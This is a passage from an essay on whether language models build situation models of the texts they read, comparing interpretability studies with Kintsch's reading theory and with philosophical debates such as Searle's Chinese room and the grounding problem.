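Late searches might also explain why the 13-billion-parameter OLMo model that Rivière and colleagues tested could often predict where David would look for the wine but not report that he had put it there. If each question starts its own search, the answers may not agree. This is only a guess, because nobody has yet traced both questions inside that model.

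Some transformers do keep an updated state. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews work on a small network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Probing classifiers could read the board from the network's internal activity, and changing this internal board changed its moves as expected. The review adds that it is still unclear exactly how the network uses the structure of its internal board. Whether a move is legal in Othello depends on pieces all over the board, whereas a question about one box doesn't depend on the other six, so a model can answer it without tracking them all.

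Reasoning models may also differ, since they write out intermediate steps. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) examined networks that do this on artificial problems made up of a series of changes. The networks computed the new state at each written step, using nearly the same components each time. A model that writes down the contents of every box after each operation has an updated representation of the scene, although part of it is in the text.

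People don't always build a complete, constantly updated scene when they read, so it would be unfair to expect one from a language model. Readers often work out a spatial layout only if the plot depends on it. But a reader has to interpret a sentence before she forgets its wording, whereas a transformer keeps the vectors of every earlier word and can do this later.

### What the activity shows in longer stories

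Most of these experiments use a few sentences about boxes or drinks. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (October 2026), Jung, Kim and colleagues looked for information about events that a model hadn't written yet. They had four open-weight models write 500 long stories each. Another model marked 23,355 important events and labeled each as a change within a character, between characters or in the story's world. The researchers then trained probing classifiers to predict what kind of event would come next and what kinds would follow it.

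The classifiers predicted at least the next four events better than a baseline that uses only how common each kind of event is. But beyond the next event, classifiers given only a separate model's summary vector of the text so far did about as well as these. Much of what the classifiers predicted may therefore follow from the story itself. After a bitter quarrel, for example, almost any reader would expect more trouble between the characters.

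To influence OLMo's stories, the researchers added a direction to the model's vectors throughout its writing. A classifier had associated this direction with social events, meaning changes between characters. The share of social events rose by 17 percentage points, and it fell by 24 when they subtracted the direction. At twice the strength, the share rose by 26 points and fell by 33, but 7 of the 100 stories written with the direction added contained no events at all. A random direction of the same strength also lowered the share, so some of the changes did not depend on what the direction represented. Gemma's classifiers had the highest scores, yet adding and subtracting the direction both reduced social events in its stories, and much of the writing broke down.

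These results concern types of event, so they are closer to a schema than to a situation model. The direction makes changes between characters more likely without specifying who quarrels with whom. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) found that disabling components associated with narrative made models worse at predicting stories than at predicting other texts. This result is also closer to a schema than to a situation model.

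In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) compared how nine models and Wikipedia contributors summarized 150 novels. They matched each summary sentence to the chapters it describes. The human summaries covered the books fairly evenly, while most models concentrated on the endings, especially when they had the full text.

For one model, Qwen 3.5 9B, they also measured how much attention it gave each chapter of four novels while writing each sentence. In 63 percent of cases, the chapter that received the most attention was one the sentence described. The figure was 86 or 95 percent for *Carmilla*, which has 17 chapters, and 25 or 33 percent for *Rookwood*, which has 51, depending on the instructions. The model seems to go back to the relevant passage as it writes, but has more trouble finding it in a longer book. Attention shows only where a model draws information from, not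 what it takes from a chapter or whether it had already combined that chapter with others.

### Layers compared with cycles

The layers of a transformer resemble cycles of integration in that attention and integration both pass activity between items in proportion to the strength of their links, but the two processes differ in important details.

| | Construction-integration | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
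| What changes | one activation value for each proposition | a vector for each token |
| Links | the same in every cycle | new attention weights in every layer |
| End of the process | when activations stop changing | after a fixed number of layers |
| Normalising | all activations together add up to 1 | the weights with which one token attends to others add up to 1 |
| Context | plays no part in construction | has an effect from the first layer |

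ALBERT comes closest to Kintsch's procedure because it uses the same trained weights in every layer, although its attention still changes with the vectors. The path of information in the telephone sentence also looks a little like integration, since the last word influences the rest of the sentence before the model resolves the pronoun. But Kintsch's integration requires both readings to be present at first and one to fade, which the interventions don't show. A researcher could test for this by training a probing classifier to detect "he is Paul" and "he is George" at each layer and checking whether the scores for both rise before one falls.

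Normalisation in a transformer resembles normalisation in Kintsch's network only in name. In Kintsch's network it makes propositions compete. In a transformer it sets the proportions in which a token receives information from the tokens it attends to, and a token that gets little attention keeps its own vector.

Long-term working memory is a better parallel to lookbacks, since it also relies on small cues. But a cue in Kintsch's theory retrieves a network that the reader has already integrated, whereas the language model reading the restaurant story uses its labels to find a single drink.

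The timing also differs. Kintsch's simulated reader settles on the judge before anyone asks who is sending whom to prison. A language model may leave such matters open until asked. It can't postpone everything, though, because it learned by predicting the next word, and each prediction is like answering a small question. This may be why the models in the cheeseburger study assigned a low probability to Mary's order without being asked about her diet.

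Kintsch's program would have trouble with the box task too. "The hat is in Box 3" and "Remove the hat from Box 3" share two arguments, so integration links them positively and each keeps the other active. Unless the modeller adds a negative link by hand, the simulation ends with the hat still represented as being in Box 3.

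## Whether having a situation model amounts to understanding

Psychologists introduced situation models to explain what a person does when she understands a text. If a machine can build one as well, it seems to follow that the machine understands too:

1. To understand a text is to build a situation model of what the text describes.
2. Some artificial systems build situation models of the texts they process.
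3. Those systems therefore understand the texts.

The conclusion follows only if "situation model" means the same thing in both premises, and much of the dispute turns on whether it does.

### Why psychologists accept the first premise

Zwaan and Radvansky list eight works that treat building a coherent situation model as "tantamount" to comprehending a text. Evidence for this definition comes from a 1990 study by Gernsbacher, Varner and Faust, in which college students followed stories in writing, speech and pictures. Students who did well on one kind tended to do well on the others. The correlation was .92 between written and spoken stories, and at least .72 between pictures and either kind of language. A skill that carries over to pictures can't be purely verbal, and Zwaan and Radvansky think it is very probably the ability to build a situation model.

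Another study used French sentences in which "elle" refers to a Catholic tradition, so the correct English translation is "it". American graduate students of French wrote "it" 90 percent of the time. Undergraduates in their third semester wrote "he" or "she" 63 percent of the time, as one would expect if they translated each sentence separately and lost track of what the passage was about.

These findings suggest that people who understand a text have a situation model, but not that having one is enough for understanding. The people in these experiments also had senses, bodies and years of experience with the things the words refer to. Defining understanding as having a situation model could therefore fit people well but leave out something that every person has and a machine might lack.

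McClelland, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding*, applied the first premise to machines. They hold that understanding a situation means constructing a representation of its objects, their properties and relations, and what results. For example, if John spreads jam on bread with a knife that someone has dipped in poison, a reader who represents the situation knows that the bread is now poisonous and that John may die if he eats it. They allow that the representation may be incomplete or wrong. On this view, a reader who thinks the lawyer is sending the defendant to prison has still understood a situation, though not the one in the text.

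McClelland and colleagues thought that the language systems of 2020 fell short because most learned only from text and they had no memory beyond a fixed stretch of it. GPT-3 could pick up a new word and use it correctly a sentence later, but it lost the word once the text was cleared, much as a patient with medial temporal lobe damage would. The researchers proposed a system that would learn from pictures and descriptions together and store past episodes. They were encouraged by an agent that learned to follow instructions in a simulated room. During training it lifted 20 objects but put only 10 of them in a particular place, and it could then put the other 10 there with over 90 percent accuracy. Agents that saw only still images, or a flat grid from a fixed viewpoint, generalized much worse.

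McClelland and colleagues, then, accepted the first premise but thought that the second was not yet true and that engineers could add what was missing. Leading models now take in far longer texts, and many also process images.

### What would make the second premise true

Artificial intelligence researchers more often speak of world models, internal models of how some part of the world works. *Beyond World Models* (2025) quotes two well-known researchers on the subject. Yann LeCun suggested in 2022 that animals and people may owe their superior learning to world models. Andrew Ng wrote in 2023 that language models do, "to some extent", understand the world, citing the network that learned Othello as his best evidence. Both connect understanding with having a world model, but Ng was readier to say that current systems had one.

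A world model differs slightly from a situation model. In Othello, the rules of the game correspond to a schema, and the position of the discs at a given moment corresponds to a situation model. The Othello network had something like both, whereas the evidence from stories and boxes is more mixed. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, describe a system trained on taxi routes that predicted routes well, although the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets, so good answers don't guarantee a good model. A match between a system's internal states and the world isn't enough either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that two systems can have similarly structured representations even though they respond to different properties of their input.

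Kintsch's own program easily satisfies the second premise. In the simulation of Nick's trip to the movies, part of the network is the situation model, because Kintsch and colleagues put it there. If the first premise holds without qualification, then this network, a table of 38 rows and 38 columns, understood that Nick wanted to see a film, which hardly anyone would accept. We could reply that having a situation model isn't enough for understanding, or that the table isn't really a situation model but only a description of one, which is about Nick because the researchers read it that way. The second reply fits Frank and colleagues' complaint that a node's label means something to us but not to the program.

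### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that such programs understand nothing, made in Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), is directed at a program for reading stories. In the 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about visits to restaurants. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a reader will answer no, even though this isn't stated in the story. Schank's program could do the same because it had a script for restaurants.

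Schank said in 1978 that one of these programs, SAM, understood stories. By this he meant that it could "create a linked causal chain of conceptualizations" that represented what took place, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. This is close to our first premise, and Schank said it five years before van Dijk and Kintsch published their version.

The philosopher John Searle accepted such programs as tools for studying the mind, but he rejected what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands and that the program explains how people understand. He imagined himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, knowing no Chinese. He receives a second batch with rules in English for matching it to the first, and a third batch with more rules that tell him which characters to hand back. The people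 outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and what he hands back answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, though he still understands no Chinese.

In the Chinese room, Searle does everything the computer does. He argued that if running the program doesn't make him understand Chinese, it doesn't make the computer understand it either. The computer, he said, has no understanding at all, not even the partial kind he had of German. The argument is meant to hold for any program, so it doesn't depend on how primitive Schank's were. Searle accepted that machines can think, since he considered brains to be machines, and he said that beings with a different chemistry might think too. But he denied that running a program could be enough.

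### Giving the man a situation model

Searle describes a room that has a script but no record of what happened in the particular story. We can add one by having the rule book tell the man to break each story into propositions, all in Chinese characters, and fetch related ones from a file. He then fills in a table of link strengths, and multiplies and normalises until the numbers stop changing. Construction-integration requires nothing more, and anyone who can do arithmetic could work through the courtroom example by hand. The man ends up with a slip that has .283 beside one string of characters and 0 beside another. By Kintsch's definition the room now contains a situation model, but he has no idea that the story is about a judge.

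Replacing the network with an analogue model of the kind Johnson-Laird proposed helps only a little. Suppose the man follows rules for laying out tokens on a table in the same arrangement as the fork, plate and knife described in a text. He can see that one token is to the left of another, but not that the tokens stand for tableware.

A situation model therefore doesn't answer Searle if the man is the one whose understanding matters. Many of his critics deny that he is.

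### Replies to Searle

The systems reply is that the man is only one part of the room, like a processor in a computer, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and files and do everything in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some philosophers replied that this would put two minds in one head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes David Cole's argument for this view. If people outside ask in Chinese how tall the speaker is or what she had for breakfast, the answers won't be Searle's, because his height and his breakfast play no part in producing them. If anyone understands the questions, it isn't Searle, so his failure to understand them proves little about whether anyone does.

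Situation models make this reply easier to state. While he works, the man has a situation model of a room with slips of paper and a rule book. The model of the burned hamburger is separate and is in the ledger or in the part of his memory that replaced it. His ignorance of what the second model represents doesn't show that it represents nothing.

Searle had another objection to the systems reply. At some level of description the stomach processes information too, so the same reasoning would imply that stomachs understand. He saw no principled way to draw the line, but a situation model provides one. The ledger changes in an orderly way when the story changes. For example, if the man in the story is pleased with his hamburger and leaves a large tip, different entries become active and a different answer comes out. Nothing in a stomach varies with the story like this. Searle would say that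 the ledger corresponds to the story only for someone who can read it, and he later argued that even the molecules in a wall could be given a computational interpretation. But the philosophers David Chalmers and Ned Block pointed out that a computer, unlike a wall, goes through the right states for inputs it might have received as well as for the one it did receive.

Chalmers also parodied Searle's inference that running a program can't be enough for understanding because programs are only symbols. In the parody, recipes are only symbols, symbols aren't enough to make anything crumbly, and cakes are crumbly, so carrying out a recipe can't be enough to make a cake. The reasoning fails because carrying out a recipe is a physical process, as is running a program. This shows a gap in Searle's argument, but it doesn't show that a running program produces understanding.

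Other critics distrust the thought experiment itself. Paul and Patricia Churchland compared it to a man who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves, when he is waving the magnet far too slowly to produce visible light. Steven Pinker made the same point about the Chinese room, where a person with a pencil does slowly what would have to happen very fast. We may have no reliable intuition about a system that large and slow.

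When asked how we know that other people understand, Searle replied that the issue is what we attribute to them when we say they understand, not how we know they have it. That reply has become harder to accept as final. If a system uses language as well as people do in every context, the encyclopedia notes, "real" understanding in Searle's sense would make no detectable difference.

### What the nodes contain

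Another reply to Searle accepts that a computer shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is, and proposes putting it in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle answered that the camera would only send the man in the room more symbols. The man wouldn't know that some symbols came from the camera, or that some he handed back moved the robot's legs. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this shows only that a little man inside the robot is the wrong kind of connection between symbols and the world, not that there is no right kind.

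This dispute concerns grounding, the connection of words to perception, action or the things they refer to. *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts Stevan Harnad's 1990 comparison of a system whose symbols are defined only by other symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese.

Psychologists of reading met the same problem in their own theory. When Rolf Zwaan submitted a manuscript on the event-indexing model in 1999, a critical reviewer remarked that the events were just empty nodes and asked what was in them. Zwaan (2015), in *Situation models, mental simulations, and abstract concepts in discourse comprehension*, says that he failed at the time to recognize this as the grounding problem. He later answered that the nodes contain sensorimotor simulations, in which a reader uses the systems for perception and action to partly re-create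 what it would be like to see, hear or do what the text describes.

The main experiment uses an object's shape, which a sentence implies but doesn't state. People read either "The egg is in the carton" or "There was an egg in the skillet". They then saw a picture and had to say whether the sentence had mentioned the object in it. The right answer was yes for both a whole egg and a fried one, whichever sentence they had read. But they answered faster when the picture matched the implied shape, which was a whole egg for the carton and a fried egg for the skillet. Zwaan reports that several experiments supported the prediction, and cites direct replications he carried out with Diane Pecher.

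Zwaan argued that a purely propositional theory doesn't predict this result, because neither sentence contains a proposition about shape. But in construction-integration, EGG and CARTON could retrieve WHOLE(EGG) from the reader's knowledge, just as the courtroom story retrieves a proposition about sentencing. A reader who has retrieved WHOLE(EGG) might then be quicker to accept a picture of a whole egg. The picture task may also encourage people to form images they would not form in ordinary reading. The result shows that readers represent the shape of the egg, but it is weaker evidence that they do so in a visual format.

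Zwaan himself doesn't claim that every act of understanding needs a simulation. He describes four people who hear that a high jumper jumped over a bar and injured his neck:

- Someone with little English gathers that a man jumped over something and that something happened to his neck.
- A fluent speaker who knows nothing about sport can say that he hurt it by jumping over a bar.
- Someone who has watched high jumping realizes that he went over backwards and landed on his neck.
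- Someone who has jumped that way herself may also feel something of the landing.

The second person knows enough to answer a typical comprehension question, and the third knows why the injury happened. A system trained only on text could presumably reach the third level if it had read enough about how high jumpers land. Zwaan would say the third person sees the causal link, but she only needs to know the link to explain the injury. It is much harder to imagine a system without a body reaching the fourth level.

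### An octopus and a man nobody has met

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the grounding objection to language models with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by an undersea cable. A very clever octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns the patterns in the messages. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one castaway in the other's place. It handles small talk well, but then the castaway says a bear is attacking her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't work out a useful answer. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, however large it becomes.

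The octopus has only a few conversations between two people to learn from, whereas a language model has learned from a large share of everything people have written, including a good deal about bears and sticks. So the practical prediction that such a system will have nothing useful to say hasn't held up. The claim about meaning doesn't depend on that prediction, but it does assume that words get their meaning from a connection with things outside language. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes the same observation about the related charge that language models are "stochastic parrots".

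In 2022, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, one of McClelland's co-authors, argued instead that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning, because a concept gets much of its meaning from its role among other concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates theories of this type with a state that represents "kiwi" because it is connected to "bird" and "flightless". Many words seem to work mostly like this. Nobody can point to justice, and a person can know a great deal about kiwis without having encountered one. If this view is right, we have to examine how a system's internal states relate to each other to settle whether it means anything, and knowing what it was trained on isn't enough.

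Kintsch's practice was closer to this view than to Zwaan's. In his theory, a proposition's effect depends on its links to others, and he used latent semantic analysis to derive links from text alone, though he regarded that method as incomplete. Both he and Zwaan wanted to account for the knowledge a reader brings to a text, and both thought that people associate things that occur together. They differed over whether that knowledge comes mainly from words or from perception and action.

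The theory's weak point is that relations alone can't easily distinguish two things that have all the same relations. How much of the world's structure text contains is partly an empirical question, and researchers have tested it with colour. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, describe a study that compared distances between colour words in language models with distances between the colours as people see them. The correlation was only about .2. In another study, models that saw a few examples from one part of the colour range, such as the reds, did better than chance on the rest. Text evidently carries some information about how colours look. The studies date from 2021 and 2022, and Yildirim and Paul expected larger models to do better.

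Another reply accepts that meaning needs a connection with the world but denies that the connection has to be direct. Chen and colleagues set out the view that we can talk about Napoleon, whom nobody alive has met, because we belong to a community of speakers whose use of his name goes back to people who did meet him. Some philosophers argue that a language model is connected to Napoleon in the same way, through the people who wrote its training texts. On this view, the octopus is in a better position than the story suggests, because the castaways who wrote the messages on its cable had real sticks. Critics reply that the connection also requires perception and action, or the intention to communicate, which they think such models lack.

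### Balancing a ball on a box

Yildirim and Paul tried to describe what language models know without first settling what they understand. They credit the models with instrumental knowledge, the ability to do a wide range of tasks. They contrast this with worldly knowledge, which a person has when she uses a model of objects, places or people to grasp what a statement is about. A translation program might have instrumental knowledge with little worldly knowledge, since it can learn how phrases in two languages correspond without representing what they describe.

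Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it correctly chose the ball on the box every time. When they replaced "ball" with "sphere" and "box" with "cube", it answered eight times out of ten that the cube on the sphere is easier. The physical situation is the same, so a system that consulted a model of the objects should have given the same answer. Yildirim and Paul suggest that GPT-4 was comparing how plausible the phrases were, which works for common phrases and fails for rarer ones. The test is small and the model dates from 2023, but the method of changing the surface code while keeping the situation the same, to see whether the answer changes, is sound.

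Yildirim and Paul think a system that only predicts words could acquire worldly knowledge. A network has far too few parameters to memorize its training text, so it has to compress the text, and one efficient way to compress descriptions of the world is to represent what produced them. The Othello network did something like this. They doubt that this would scale easily, because that network was trained on over a million examples of a very small world, and each square of the board had its own symbol.

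Language models probably represent the world only as precisely as their training rewards. A rough model is enough to tell whether a spilled drink will run left or right, and a more detailed one takes more computation. People also leave out detail they don't need. Readers, for example, work out the layout of a room only if the plot depends on it. So a partial or coarse situation model doesn't prove that a system works differently from us.

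Yildirim and Paul deliberately avoided the word "understanding", because it has several interpretations. They left open whether it could be analysed as worldly knowledge.

### Saying which understanding is meant

Chen and colleagues think that claims about machine understanding need to be more specific. Anyone who makes such a claim should say which system they mean, what it is supposed to understand, what they take understanding to be, and whether their evidence bears on understanding in that sense.

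Two scientists can agree on every fact about two programs and still disagree about which one understands better. One example compares programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of measurements and gets 83 percent of the answers right on a test. EQUATION calculates the distance from Newton's laws and gets 76 percent, because it ignores air resistance. A scientist who thinks that understanding is good performance may say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Another may treat performance only as evidence of understanding and choose EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time. Asking about a time that isn't in the table would favour EQUATION on either view, because LOOK-UP could not answer.

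This applies to the language models tested with stories. "Does it understand the story of David and the wine?" is too broad, because the 13-billion-parameter OLMo model could report where the wine was but was wrong about who had put it there. "Do language models understand language?" is broader still, since it covers every model of a certain design. Chen and colleagues also distinguish a trained model from the same model helped by tools or a person, which matters when a language model keeps part of its situation model in notes it has written.

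Three senses of understanding run through these disputes, and the man with the ledger does differently on each.

| Sense | What it requires | The room with a situation model |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | right answers, including when the details of the story change | understands |
| Internal representation | something inside that corresponds to the situation and produces the answers | understands, if the ledger represents the story and counts as part of the system |
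| Conscious grasp | an experience of knowing what the story is about | the man doesn't understand, and critics disagree about whether anything else in the room could |

The requirement that words be grounded is separate and can be added to any of the three. It concerns how the system got its answers or representations, or what they are connected to.

Kintsch's theory is about the second sense of understanding. It specifies what a reader represents and how that representation forms. It also predicts performance, such as what people will recall and which inferences they will accept. But it explains why performance can mislead, since a reader with only a textbase can still summarize the passage on septal defects well. The theory supports a limited version of the argument. If a system has a representation that functions as a situation model, it understands in the second sense, but it doesn't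 follow that it understands in the third.

The theory doesn't address conscious grasp. An activation of .283 describes how strongly a proposition is present, and it would be the same whether or not the reader felt anything. Readers are not aware of integration, and their feeling of having understood isn't a reliable sign that they have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle's 1980 argument was about understanding, and his later move to consciousness doesn't follow directly from it. Someone could hold that a program understands language without being conscious, or that a robot is about as conscious as a dog without understanding language.

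Others think experience matters to at least some kinds of understanding. Chen and colleagues give the example of learning that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and then seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. Seeing the comparison adds something the number did not, though it may do so by giving the person a better model. Grief and love are harder cases, because plausibly no one can fully understand them without having felt them. Chen and colleagues note that trying to build machines that understand in this sense would raise the question of what people owe to sentient machines, but they leave that question to others.
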